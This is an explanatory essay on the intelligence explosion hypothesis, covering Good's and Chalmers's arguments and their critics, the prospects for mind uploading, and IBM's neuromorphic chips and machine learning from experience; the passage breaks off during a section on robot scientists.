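# The intelligence explosion and mind uploading as a possible first step

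## What an intelligence explosion and mind uploading mean

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical rapid rise from machines about as capable as people to machines far more capable than anyone. It would happen through recursive self-improvement, a feedback loop in which AI does the research that improves AI, and the improved AI does that research better. Mind uploading means scanning a particular person's brain and running a working copy of it on a computer. A working copy of a researcher's brain could presumably do research, so it might start the loop.

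A machine has human-level intelligence if it can do the full range of intellectual work people do, about as well as they do it. A superintelligence is a machine far more capable than any human at nearly all intellectual work. Most of the dispute is about how far apart these two levels are and how long machines would take to get from the first to the second.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

Alan Turing argued in 1951 that thinking machines, once started, would soon outstrip human powers (Muehlhauser, 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). The standard statement of the intelligence explosion comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities" of even the cleverest person. Because designing machines is one of those activities,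 an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

Good added to that last sentence the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) quotes the condition, but *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), a philosopher's analysis of the argument, ends the quotation just before it, as many people do.

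Part of the argument is true by definition. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that beats all humans at every intellectual task, which includes designing machines. If people designed the first such machine, it is also reasonable to expect that a better designer could improve on their work. But the argument leaves open how much better each new machine would be, how long it would take to build, and whether the gains would shrink from one generation to the next. Chalmers later recast the argument as numbered premises, so that a critic has to say which one fails.

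Good also started the loop with a more intelligent machine than most later writers do. His ultraintelligent machine is already a superintelligence, whereas they start with a machine that only matches people and ask whether that is enough to set off the loop.

Good thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. But he also guessed that the first one would contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and the leading AI developers now build artificial neural networks.

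### How the idea came to be called the singularity

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, introduced the word "singularity" in a 1983 opinion article and popularized it in a 1993 essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium. He used it to mean the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, a point past which our existing models of the future stop working. He wrote in the essay that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

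The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the word "singularity" to a much larger public with *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), which topped Amazon's list of science bestsellers, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Progress at light speed*. He gave the word a different meaning. The book's opening chapter, The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs*, defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life is irreversibly transformed. He bases this on a long historical trend of exponential growth across many technologies, of which AI is only one. He dates the singularity to about 2045, and in a later interview with Science Friday he was still "sticking with that prediction".

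So "singularity" covers both a claim about minds and a claim about the pace of history, and people still confuse the two. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that we are now in the singularity, he described a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which is much closer to Kurzweil's sense than to Good's.

### More intelligence, more speed, faster change

People tend to confuse machines becoming more intelligent with machines becoming faster and with society changing more quickly. Good's argument is about intelligence. Chalmers traces a separate argument about speed to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and to a short version by Eliezer Yudkowsky in 1996.

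It goes like this. Suppose that computers double in speed for every two years of work their designers put in, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The designers now think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one calendar year, the next takes six months, and so on:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

In this calculation, speed passes every finite limit within four years. Chalmers says this is physically impossible, and Yudkowsky later disowned the argument from hardware trends. But the calculation shows how such a loop could fit a great deal of work into a short time, without making the designers any cleverer. Solomonoff had a further possibility in mind, a rapidly growing population of artificial researchers, which would also get more work done without increasing the researchers' ability.

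All three differ in the hypothetical case of a drug company that employs a machine chemist exactly as able as a good human one.

- Run it a thousand times faster and it does a year's thinking in under nine hours, but it has no idea that the human chemist would not have reached eventually. That is speed without more intelligence.
- Give it insight beyond any living chemist, but let it think at an ordinary human pace, and there is more intelligence without more speed. Patients may notice nothing for years in either case, because clinical trials run at the speed of human bodies.
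- Or leave the machine as it was and sell cheap copies to every laboratory in the world. Working life could then change quickly, though no machine has become faster or cleverer.

Vinge made two of these points in passing. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. He also thought that without superhuman minds, technical progress would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

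Intelligence and speed can reinforce each other. Chalmers supposes that each generation of machines takes two years of subjective time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. After ten generations, or just under four calendar years, the machines are 1,024 times as fast and about 2.6 times as intelligent (1.1¹⁰). The result is dramatic almost entirely because of the speed. It also assumes that "10% more intelligent" has a definite meaning, which is open to doubt. Evidence for one kind of growth is therefore weak evidence for the others. We can learn little from a faster chip about how clever machines will become, or from a cleverer machine about how soon hospitals or factories will change.

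### Some vocabulary for brains and computers

A *neuron* is a nerve cell. It receives signals from other cells and fires a brief electrical pulse, called a spike, when their combined strength is high enough.

A *synapse* is the junction where one neuron passes a signal to another, usually by releasing chemicals called neurotransmitters across a tiny gap. Synapses differ in strength, which is how much a spike in one neuron affects the next.

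A *connectome* is a map of the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses that connect them. It is roughly a wiring diagram, and it leaves out much about how the neurons and synapses behave.

*Plasticity* is the set of changes in neurons and synapses that let a brain learn and remember. A brain copy that lacked plasticity could not learn from experience.

A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons, a mouse 70 million and a human 86 billion, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. The Kurzweil Library's chapter gives a figure of 100 trillion for the connections in a human brain.

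In AI, a *model* is a program that turns inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer. Most current AI models are artificial neural networks, whose basic units are very simplified versions of neurons. A network's behavior depends on a huge collection of adjustable numbers, and *training* means adjusting them repeatedly until the outputs score well on examples or tasks. *Compute* is the computing power available to train, test or run a model.

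The speed of a brain copied onto a computer would depend on how much compute it had. Kurzweil estimates that electronic circuits switch several million times faster than neurons, so a copy might think far faster than the original. But a brain does a vast number of things at once, and the computer would have to reproduce all of them. With too little compute, the copy would run slower than the original.

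### Two routes to a machine as capable as a person

One way to get human-level machine intelligence is to design it. Programmers can write the rules of reasoning by hand, as much early AI research hoped to do, or they can build a system that learns and then train it. The other way is to copy the human brain. Kurzweil's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (Scientific American, 2008) presents both approaches. It describes copying a brain frozen shortly before death by examining it one very thin slice at a time, recording every neuron and connection, and re-creating the whole arrangement on a computer.

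A copy of this kind is an *emulation*, a computer model that reproduces a brain's behaviour by reproducing its internal causes, down to some chosen level of detail. A *simulation* only has to match the outputs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write convincingly in that person's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. This example is not an exact test for what counts as an emulation.

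Copying a brain once seemed to require less understanding of thought than designing an intelligent machine. Good had written that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require a better understanding of the brain, of human thought, or of both. To copy a brain, one would need to know how each kind of neuron and synapse behaves locally, and then measure how they are all arranged, but one would not have to explain how the whole brain does algebra or feels resentment. *How to upload a mind in three not so easy steps* compares this to an ordinary PC emulating a handheld game console and running the console's own games.

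Emulation seemed to have a real advantage at the time because it did not require researchers to understand how thinking works. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) argued in *Whole brain emulation* that researchers could probably achieve it by extending technologies they already had, which could not be said of artificial intelligence. Two years later, Chalmers judged that the main obstacle to AI was finding the right algorithms, and that no one had come close. Emulation also appealed to people interested in what would follow. An emulation would start out no cleverer than the person scanned, but its owners could run it faster or make many copies. The economist Robin Hanson has built a whole scenario for society on that possibility.

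The contrast has since weakened. Training an AI turned out to need much less theory of thought than Good supposed. Developers choose the network's general design, the data and the measure of success, and training sets the network's internal numbers, so nobody has to work out first how a person reasons. Copying a brain, meanwhile, needs more understanding than the manuscript comparison suggests, because the copyist has to know which of the brain's features matter. Zanichelli and colleagues list hormones, supporting cells called glia and the movement of signalling molecules among the features a faithful emulation might have to include, and they treat this as a question only experiments can settle.

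As of December 2026, trained AI is far more advanced than brain emulation. It does much skilled intellectual work, including programming and research mathematics. Nobody has emulated a human or mouse brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe work towards emulating either as still at the proof-of-concept stage. A Japanese and American team has used the supercomputer Fugaku to run a model of the mouse cortex, the brain's outer layer, with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses. But as SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* explains, the team built it from databases of cell types and connections, so it simulates one part of a mouse brain and does not copy any particular mouse's. In May 2026 the Allen Institute described human brain emulation as "likely a few decades away". One of its investigators worked on both the cortex model and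 the 2025 emulation report. Maximilian Schons, who led that report, gives much the same estimate in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, though he had found the idea absurd a few years before.

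## The argument that human-level machines would lead to far more capable ones

The numbered version of Good's argument that Chalmers published in 2010 uses three terms:

- *AI* means a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. In ordinary use the term also covers much weaker machines.
- *AI+* means a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- *AI++*, or superintelligence, means a machine that exceeds the most intelligent human by at least as much as that human exceeds a mouse.

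The argument then goes:

1. Absent defeaters, people will build AI before long.
2. Absent defeaters, AI will lead to AI+ soon after.
3. Absent defeaters, AI+ will lead to AI++ soon after that.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI++ before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so someone who thinks human-level machines are 150 years away can accept the whole argument. In 2010, he himself put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, though he would have been surprised to see it within thirty years. Robin Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter, partly because human intelligence is rising anyway, with IQ scores going up about three points a decade. Chalmers replied in 2012 that three centuries of this would add 90 points, which might produce people at the level of AI+, but that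 this increase would be far smaller than the gap between a mouse and a human.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. A nuclear war could be a defeater, as could a lasting worldwide ban or machines that see no reason to build their successors. Chalmers thinks the most likely defeaters are motivational, meaning that people or machines could create such systems but choose not to, or somebody prevents them.

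The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers give the argument as a talk in New York, complained that this escape clause reduces it to the claim that something is true unless it isn't. That is unfair to the written version. If designers ran out of ways to improve their machines, Chalmers could not call that a defeater, because they would no longer have the ability in question and one of his premises would be false. But Pigliucci has a point about resources. Chalmers counts shortages of energy and money as defeaters, though he admits one could instead say that designers who lack them never had the ability. This makes the argument much weaker than a forecast, since he could still maintain that it was sound if a shortage of chips held machines at the human level for two hundred years.

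### Premise 1: machines can match people

Chalmers supports the first premise mainly with the possibility of brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, in the sense that its parts interact according to laws, and that people will be able to emulate it within centuries. The emulation would behave roughly as the original person does, so it would count as AI. In 2012 Chalmers added a rough timetable, which he did not present as science. He expected good simulations of individual cells, their connections and their plasticity by the end of this century, and allowed a second century for whatever else in the brain matters and a third for the body and its surroundings.

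Some critics deny that a computer could do what a brain does. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose argue from a theorem of Kurt Gödel's that human mathematical thought goes beyond what any computer program can do. Chalmers thinks they are wrong, but he also points out that AI in his sense need not be a computer. If the brain relies on some unusual quantum process, as Penrose believes, engineers could presumably build a machine that uses the same process. John Searle objects instead that a machine might behave just like a person and understand nothing. Chalmers sets this aside by measuring intelligence through behavior alone. A machine that produces superintelligent work will change the world whether or not it has a mind. Chalmers sees little evidence for the remaining view, that something nonphysical steers the brain and no one could reproduce it.

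Chalmers also argued from evolution, which produced human-level intelligence without foresight. People have foresight, so they should be able to produce it much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that even if intelligence evolves on very few planets, anyone who asks how easily it evolves will be living on one of them, so our own existence is poor evidence that evolution produces it easily. The separate evolution of intelligence in octopuses is better evidence, because we could have existed without it. Chalmers accepted enough of this objection to give evolution a secondary role and rely mainly on emulation to support the premise.

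The premise no longer depends much on either argument. Machine learning was one of the other routes to AI that Chalmers listed, and the work trained systems already do is better evidence for the premise than the prospect of brain emulation.

### Premise 2: getting past the human level

Chalmers argues that whether AI leads to AI+ depends on how people make the AI. He calls a method *extendible* if its users can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. If an extendible method produces AI, then AI+ follows almost by definition. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but it is not extendible, because parents can't easily improve the process to have more intelligent children.

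Brain emulation has the same drawback. Suppose a team scans a competent but unremarkable engineer. The first emulation makes mistakes the engineer would never make. As the team improves the scan, these mistakes disappear and the copy gets better at engineering. But it stops improving once it is as good as the engineer, because a more detailed scan only makes the copy more like the original.

Chalmers sees several ways emulation could still help. People could run emulated researchers on fast hardware, or in large groups, to look for an extendible method. They could also alter an emulation to make it more intelligent, or study it to learn how thinking works. All of these go beyond copying, so mind uploading could make premise 1 true and supply workers for the next step, but somebody would still have to discover how to build a better mind than the ones copied.

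Machine learning looks far more extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended forever. Chalmers replied that premise 2 needs only a small extension. But he defines AI as starting at the level of an average person and AI+ as above the most intelligent one, so the extension has to cover the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein. It would be small if the first AI were already about as good as the best people. A critic could also argue that human intelligence is the highest possible, or that no easy path leads beyond it. Chalmers finds it unlikely that evolution happened to stop at such a point.

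### Premise 3: better designers and their successors

The last step rests on what Chalmers calls the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people have an intelligence of 100 on some scale, and the best machine they can design has 110, or 1.1 times as much. By the thesis, the best machine that this machine can design is at least 1.1 times as intelligent as the best one people can design, so it has at least 121. The same reasoning applies to each later machine, so after *n* generations the level is at least 100 × 1.1ⁿ.

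Now suppose that the thesis fails, and that each gain in points is only half the previous one. The first machine still has 110. The next has 115, then 117.5, and the total can never go past

100 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 120

| Generation | Each gain is 10% of the last level | Each gain is half the previous gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115 |
| 3 | 133 | 117.5 |
| 10 | 259 | 119.98 |
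| 49 | 10,672 | just under 120 |

If superintelligence means a hundred times the human level, the first chain of designers reaches it in the 49th generation and the second never gets near it, even though every machine in both chains designs a better machine than itself. Good's observation that a better designer can improve on the last design is therefore not enough to show that an explosion would follow. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) reports a similar point from the AI researcher Toby Walsh, that a system might improve itself an infinite number of times and still stay below some fixed level.

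However, the total need not level off just because the gains shrink. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, points out that if the *n*th gain is proportional to 1/*n*, the total eventually passes every limit. But with gains of 10, 5, 3.33, 2.5 and so on, getting from 100 to 200 takes 12,367 generations, so for practical purposes this chain is much closer to the second than to the first.

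Chalmers does not need the thesis to hold indefinitely, since about a hundred generations would be more than enough. But the generations must be short, because he said "within decades" and 49 generations of two years each would take 98 years. He relies on AI+ running on hardware much faster than a brain to make them short enough.

Chalmers gives little evidence for the thesis itself. He expects a 10% increase in intelligence to bring breakthroughs that make the next increase larger than 10%. His one example is Alan Turing, whose abilities, he says, were not so far above an average person's, but who designed a computer where the average person would have designed nothing of importance. The philosopher David Thorstad objects in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024) that this example comes from a single moment very early in the history of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries,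 so it can't show that large gains would continue. He adds that the example treats intelligence and skill at design as the same thing. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was and could not have designed a computer. Both criticisms seem right, and without the example Chalmers has little support for the thesis.

A teacher in the audience at one of Chalmers's talks offered a parody that shows the same weakness. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher, better at teaching than any teacher alive, could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow, which nobody expects. As Chalmers notes, a teacher who is 10% better may not turn out pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the limits of the human brain would presumably shrink the gains. Designing machines may be different, because a designer can change the machine's architecture,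 while a teacher has to work with the pupil's brain. But that difference depends on facts about machines, which the form of Good's argument doesn't establish.

### What the numbers measure

The example gave intelligence a number, which nobody knows how to do, and this was Pigliucci's main complaint. He wrote that Chalmers's talk left AI, AI+ and AI++ undefined, and that no one could tell them apart without a way to measure intelligence. When he and others pressed the point, Chalmers resorted to an unspecified quantity *G*.

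The published paper defines the three terms, but only by comparison with people and mice, so the complaint still partly holds. The paper also gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on the concept of intelligence. Chalmers needs only an ability *G*, such that a system with more *G* can build systems with proportionately more *G*, and an ability *H* that we care about and that rises when *G* does. An explosion in *G* would then produce one in *H*. For example, *G* might be skill at programming and *H* some kind of reasoning.

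This avoids the definition, but someone then has to find an ability that can be used to improve itself and show that improving it also improves other abilities. Chalmers admits that the second part is an open question. For example, skill at programming might correlate with skill at science but have little to do with skill at making peace.

In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter (2012) defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. A system's score is its expected performance averaged over all of them, with simpler environments counting for more. The score always lies between 0 and 1, so intelligence has an upper limit on this measure. The highest possible score belongs to an ideal agent that no computer could run.

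Hutter explains the ceiling with games. Almost anyone can learn the perfect strategy for tic-tac-toe, so a faster player is no better. Chess has a perfect strategy too, but it would take far too much computation to carry out, so programs can keep getting closer to it without reaching it. Someone could make this progress look like an explosion by replacing the score *I* with 1/(1 − *I*), so that 0.9 becomes 10, 0.99 becomes 100 and 0.999 becomes 1,000, even though the play hardly changes. Hutter thinks the original scale is more sensible for chess. In the real world, the important question is how far below the ceiling people are. He doubts that they are near it but says he can't rule it out.

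The choice of measurement scale also affects the historical evidence. Thorstad cites a survey in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and models of oil reservoirs. But the gains in chess and Go are measured in Elo ratings, and Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a player's strength. Each 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by ten. The same progress is linear in Elo and exponential in odds, so we can't tell from the two games how fast machines have improved. Ord's point doesn't affect Thorstad's evidence from the other three tasks, which don't use Elo. That evidence counts mostly against people who predict an explosion from hardware trends, which Chalmers doesn't do.

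On a logarithmic scale, the first chain would rise in a straight line, still without limit, and the second would still level off. Chalmers concedes that his argument will always fail on some scales, and he restricts it to measures that fit our ordinary idea of intelligence.

*Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent* (2019) shows that, on one formal measure, a machine cannot design a more intelligent successor if it knows the successor's code and knows that everything the successor believes about mathematics is true. The measure ranks machines by how far they can count past infinity, using what mathematicians call ordinals. A machine with that knowledge can work out an ordinal larger than any the successor knows, so the successor is less intelligent. The result does not apply to developers of trained AI, who know the system's code but have no guarantee that its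 mathematical beliefs are all true.

Hutter also asks who would notice an explosion in speed alone. Suppose that the inhabitants of a simulated world, and everything around them, ran a million times faster. They would notice no change except that the outside world had slowed almost to a halt. People outside would soon be unable to follow what was happening inside. Nobody in either place would observe an increase in intelligence. Chalmers thinks they might observe one, because the speed-up would probably be uneven and better algorithms would show up as differences in kind.

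### Harder ideas and bottlenecks

Chalmers regretted in 2012 that no one who wrote about his paper had examined the proportionality thesis. Thorstad examined it in a 2024 paper. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a sound concept and that machines may come close to the human level, but he doubts that the gains would continue.

Research usually gets harder as it goes on. Thorstad compares it to fishing in a pond without putting anything back, where the first fish are easy to catch and later ones are warier and live deeper. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to less than one. Chip makers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip from 1971 to 2014, but by the end each doubling took about eighteen times as much research effort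 as at the start. Thorstad thinks that having machines do the research doesn't help with this, because the difficulty lies in the problem itself.

The amount of research the machines can do still matters, though. Chip makers kept up their pace by adding people and money. In an intelligence explosion, each generation of machines would also add to the research effort, and the outcome depends on whether that effort grows faster than the difficulty. Drugs and transistors are evidence that the difficulty grows. But better drugs don't discover new drugs, so these examples can't show whether the machines' research effort would grow faster.

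Thorstad's other main point is that bottlenecks limit how much machines can speed up progress. If machines could instantly do nine-tenths of a ten-hour job, the rest would still take an hour, so the job would get done at most ten times faster. Improving AI hardware involves mining, building factories and generating electricity, and a delay in any one of them can hold up the others. Energy, heat and the size of atoms set further limits. Chalmers could call some of these obstacles defeaters and keep his conclusion, but then it would no longer give us reason to expect superintelligence.

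Thorstad argues against the hypothesis that growth would keep accelerating until machines were orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, whereas Chalmers's argument needs only steady proportional gains for a limited number of generations. Thorstad also concedes that falling research productivity may not prevent progress a short way past current knowledge. His objections therefore weaken premise 3 considerably but premise 2 only a little.

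Chalmers had answered an earlier version of the worry from McDermott. He agreed that any one method will eventually stop producing improvements, but expected more intelligent designers to keep finding new ones. He also thought it would be very surprising if evolution had come near the limits of possible intelligence. Even if he is right about evolution, machines could get stuck long before those limits. Ord notes that even the best possible neural network might fall far short of what the same hardware could achieve, and that training data may lack what a system needs to learn some skills. Chalmers's reply therefore depends largely on designers finding each new method before the old one stops working, and he has no proof that they would.

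As a fallback, Chalmers argues that even if machines soon stopped getting more intelligent, they could become faster and more numerous. He imagines a being that does in one second what the Manhattan Project's hundreds of geniuses did in five years, and says it would be very close to AI++. Many people would agree, but he stipulated at the start that speed alone does not count as intelligence, so by his own definitions this would be a different kind of explosion.

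### What defenders of the argument now claim

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, answer recent philosophical critics by separating a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety as the strong one, and that it has better arguments for it and faces weaker objections. They also defend the strong version, using a mathematical model and evidence on the pace of machine learning. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concedes more, calling the most extreme scenarios highly improbable, but holds that self-improving AI could still change enough in a short time to matter for safety.

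A rapid advance would be enough for the more modest claim even if it stopped well short of AI++. Thorstad's objections do little to weaken this claim, since he mainly denies that the growth would last. But the claim does not support premise 3, which is about reaching superintelligence.

A difficulty with Chalmers's fallback came up when Kirk-Giannini discussed the paper online. He imagined a machine that could duplicate a talented researcher called Ava. The copies would bring no new ideas or training, but they could retrain, whereas a company that keeps hiring has to accept less and less able engineers. A commenter replied that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all of Ava's blind spots. Tadepalli (2026) raises a related doubt in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. Standard growth models imply that enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec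 Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models, and Tadepalli finds this implausible.

Tadepalli treats what AI can do and how efficiently it does it as separate requirements, and estimates both from recent progress. With compute and the number of human researchers held fixed, AI progress keeps accelerating in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations.

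## Can machines learn from experience and form hypotheses?

A machine that improves AI has to do research, which means forming hypotheses and learning from the results of testing them. On 18 August 2011, IBM announced two experimental chips and called computers built from such chips "cognitive computers". According to its press release, reprinted in HotHardware's *IBM Unveils Cognitive Computing Chips* (2011), these computers "are expected to learn through experiences, find correlations, create hypotheses" and learn from the outcomes.

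IBM Research's blog post from the same day, *IBM's first cognitive computing chips mimic functions of the brain*, leaves out the words "expected to" and says that cognitive computers "will learn dynamically through experiences". The University of California, Merced, a partner in the project, kept the words in the text of its announcement, *Researchers Assist IBM in Cognitive Computer Chip Design* (2011), but the subtitle describes "computers that can learn through experience" and create hypotheses, as if such computers already existed.

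IBM had demonstrated simple applications in navigation, machine vision, pattern recognition, associative memory and classification. It did not report that a chip had formed a hypothesis. Forming hypotheses was a goal of the SyNAPSE project, for which DARPA, the US military's research agency, had just given IBM and its partners another $21 million. Each of the 2011 chips had 256 neurons, and the long-term aim was a system with ten billion neurons and a hundred trillion synapses that would use one kilowatt of power.

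### How the two chips worked

The chips used spiking neurons. In the simplest design, such a neuron adds up the strengths of the synapses through which spikes arrive, fires when the total reaches a threshold, and then resets the total to zero. Suppose the threshold is 10 and the neuron has three synapses, with strengths 4, 4 and 3. Spikes through the first two bring the total to only 8, but a spike through the third brings it to 11, so the neuron fires. In many versions the total also leaks away over time, so spikes have to arrive close together to make the neuron fire.

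The two chips differed in their synapses. One had 262,144 programmable synapses, in a grid of 1,024 input lines crossing 256 neurons, and did not learn. *A Digital Neurosynaptic Core using Embedded Crossbar Memory* (Merolla, Arthur and colleagues, 2011) describes training a network to recognize digits "offline", away from the chip, and then copying the learned synapse strengths onto it. *Building Block of a Programmable Neuromorphic Substrate* (Modha, 2012) lists four demonstrations on the same design: a robot driving in a virtual environment, the video game Pong, digit recognition and an associative memory. So the navigation IBM mentioned in 2011 probably ran on the chip that could not learn.

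The other chip had 65,536 learning synapses, which could change while the chip was running. *A 45nm CMOS neuromorphic chip with a scalable architecture* (2011) describes the rule for these changes, called spike-timing-dependent plasticity. If neuron A fires just before neuron B, A may have helped make B fire, so the synapse from A to B gets stronger. If A fires just after B, it can't have helped, so the synapse gets weaker. *Memory and information processing in neuromorphic systems* (Indiveri and Liu, 2015) reports that in a brain, the timing matters over tens to hundreds of milliseconds, and the resulting changes can last for hours or weeks. IBM's version was cruder because each synapse was either on or off.

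This is enough for an associative memory, which recalls a whole pattern from part of it. If the chip keeps receiving the same picture, the neurons that respond to its different parts keep firing together, and the synapses between them switch on. Later, half the picture can set off the neurons for the other half. The chip has learned from experience in a narrow but real sense. However, it has only found a correlation. To form a hypothesis, it would have to propose an explanation for why the parts go together or make a prediction about a new case.

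### The "cat brain" simulation

IBM's blog post also cited a simulation from November 2009 as "substantiating the feasibility of a cognitive computing chip". A team led by Dharmendra Modha, who also led the chip project, had used a supercomputer with 147,456 processors to run a model with more neurons and synapses than a cat's cortex. The largest version had 1.62 billion neurons and 8.61 trillion synapses (Modha, 2009, *The Cat is Out of the Bag and BlueMatter*). The simulations ran about 83 to 1,000 times slower than real time. The model's synapses were plastic, and much of its wiring followed statistics from studies of cats, though it did not copy any particular cat's brain. When the team stimulated the model, activity spread through it much as it does through real cortex.

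Henry Markram, a neuroscientist who led the rival Blue Brain project and had pioneered work on spike timing, sent IBM a furious letter and copied it to reporters. Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM's Cat Brain Simulation* (2009) quotes him calling the simulation a "hoax and a PR stunt". In the full letter, reposted by jbenet (2012), he objected that the model treated each neuron as a single point, without branches or detailed ion channels, the pores that carry a neuron's electrical currents. He also called the model's synapses trivial and its learning rule a joke, and said that anyone with a big enough computer could do the same.

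Markram was right that the model left out most of the biology, but Modha's team had not claimed that it behaved like a cat. They wrote in the announcement that the cat-scale simulation "does not chase the rat". They also showed a film of a stimulus shaped like the IBM logo spreading through the model, and warned that the model was not learning the logo. IEEE Spectrum's *The Cat Brain Cliff Notes* (2009) reports that Modha kept correcting journalists who called it a cat brain. The simulation won the Gordon Bell Prize for high-performance computing, and a member of a competing team told the magazine that spreading the work so evenly over that many processors was impressive.

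Markram's objection also applied to his own project. In Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations*, the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung accepted that Blue Brain had much more realistic neurons. But it connected them at random, because nobody had a connectome of the cortex, and it had no clear test of success. Seung wrote that anyone can simulate a huge number of equations and say that the result is like a brain.

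The simulation therefore gave very little support to IBM's claim about learning. It showed that a computer could run a model with as many neurons and synapses as a cat has, and that the model's activity looked lifelike in some ways. The team did not report any task that the model had learned to do.

### What became of the chips

IBM (2014) announced the next chip, TrueNorth, in August 2014. It was a larger version of the earlier design that did not learn, with a million neurons and 256 million synapses, and it used only 70 milliwatts. Its synapses were all programmable but, as Indiveri and Liu point out, had no plasticity, so the chip could not learn while running or form memories.

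Its successor, NorthPole, is even further from the 2011 plan. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a cabinet of 288 NorthPole cards that runs language models on 30 kilowatts. The models are trained elsewhere before being loaded onto the cards. Modha told *PNAS* in 2025 that his team was "driven not so much by neuroscience" as by the mathematical potential of the chip's design. In *The Long Arc*, Modha (2026) described 22 years of this work at IBM as pioneering "AI inference", which means running models that have already learned.

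IBM's programme produced very efficient chips, but its main line dropped the learning that the 2011 announcement had promised. Other kinds of machine have since provided much better evidence that such learning is possible.

### Three kinds of learning from experience

A system learns from experience if what it encounters changes it in a way that makes it better at some task. It can do this at three different stages:

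- *Learning in training* happens before release, when training sets the model's internal numbers.
- *Learning within a task* happens while the model is working. Its numbers stay the same, but it uses what it has found out so far to decide what to do next.
- *Lasting learning after release* carries over to later tasks, without the developers having to train the model again.

Suppose a company asks a language model to check its accounts. The model learned bookkeeping in training. Halfway through the task, it notices that the Danish office records refunds as negative sales, and it handles them correctly from then on. It has learned this within the task, but if it starts afresh next month, it will have to work it out again.

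The company could have the model save a note about the refunds and read it next time. This is a limited kind of lasting learning, since the system as a whole does better, though the model's network is unchanged. But notes can't hold everything. A bookkeeper who has spent a year on the same accounts gets quicker at spotting odd entries, and probably couldn't write down how.

In late 2026, developers still generally release large language models with their internal numbers fixed and put what they learn from users into a later version. Changing the numbers during use is risky because a network that adjusts to new examples can lose what it learned from old ones.

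Researchers have achieved this kind of learning on a small scale, using Intel's brain-inspired chip. *Online Continual Learning on Intel Loihi 2* (2025) describes a system that stores a typical example of each kind of object. When a new object is unlike any of them, the system assigns it a new neuron, which helps protect what the other neurons have learned. It also adjusts how fast each neuron learns according to whether its answers have been correct. Each step of predicting and learning takes a third of a millisecond. *CLANE* (2026) extends the method to recognizing actions on camera. The system keeps learning new kinds of action on the chip, but only after developers have trained the part that picks out visual features. These systems are much closer to what IBM promised than TrueNorth was, but they learn categories and don't form hypotheses about them.

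An intelligence explosion may not require models that retain what they learn after release. If one model discovers a better training method, its developers can use that method to train the next model, even if the first remembers nothing. Retaining what it learns matters more for a machine that has to replace a particular employee, because much of that employee's value comes from years in the same job.

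### Adam, a machine that tested its own hypotheses

A hypothesis is a claim that goes beyond what anyone has observed and could turn out to be false. After proposing one, a researcher has to work out what should happen if it is true, check whether that happens, and then become more or less confident in the hypothesis or replace it. *Genesis* (2024) uses the term "robot scientist" for a machine that goes through this whole cycle repeatedly, including the physical experiments.

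Revision can be a matter of simple arithmetic. Suppose a machine gives a 20% chance to the hypothesis that a certain gene produces a certain enzyme. It plans an experiment that would give a positive result 90% of the time if the hypothesis were true and 10% of the time if it were false. After a positive result, the probability of the hypothesis is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

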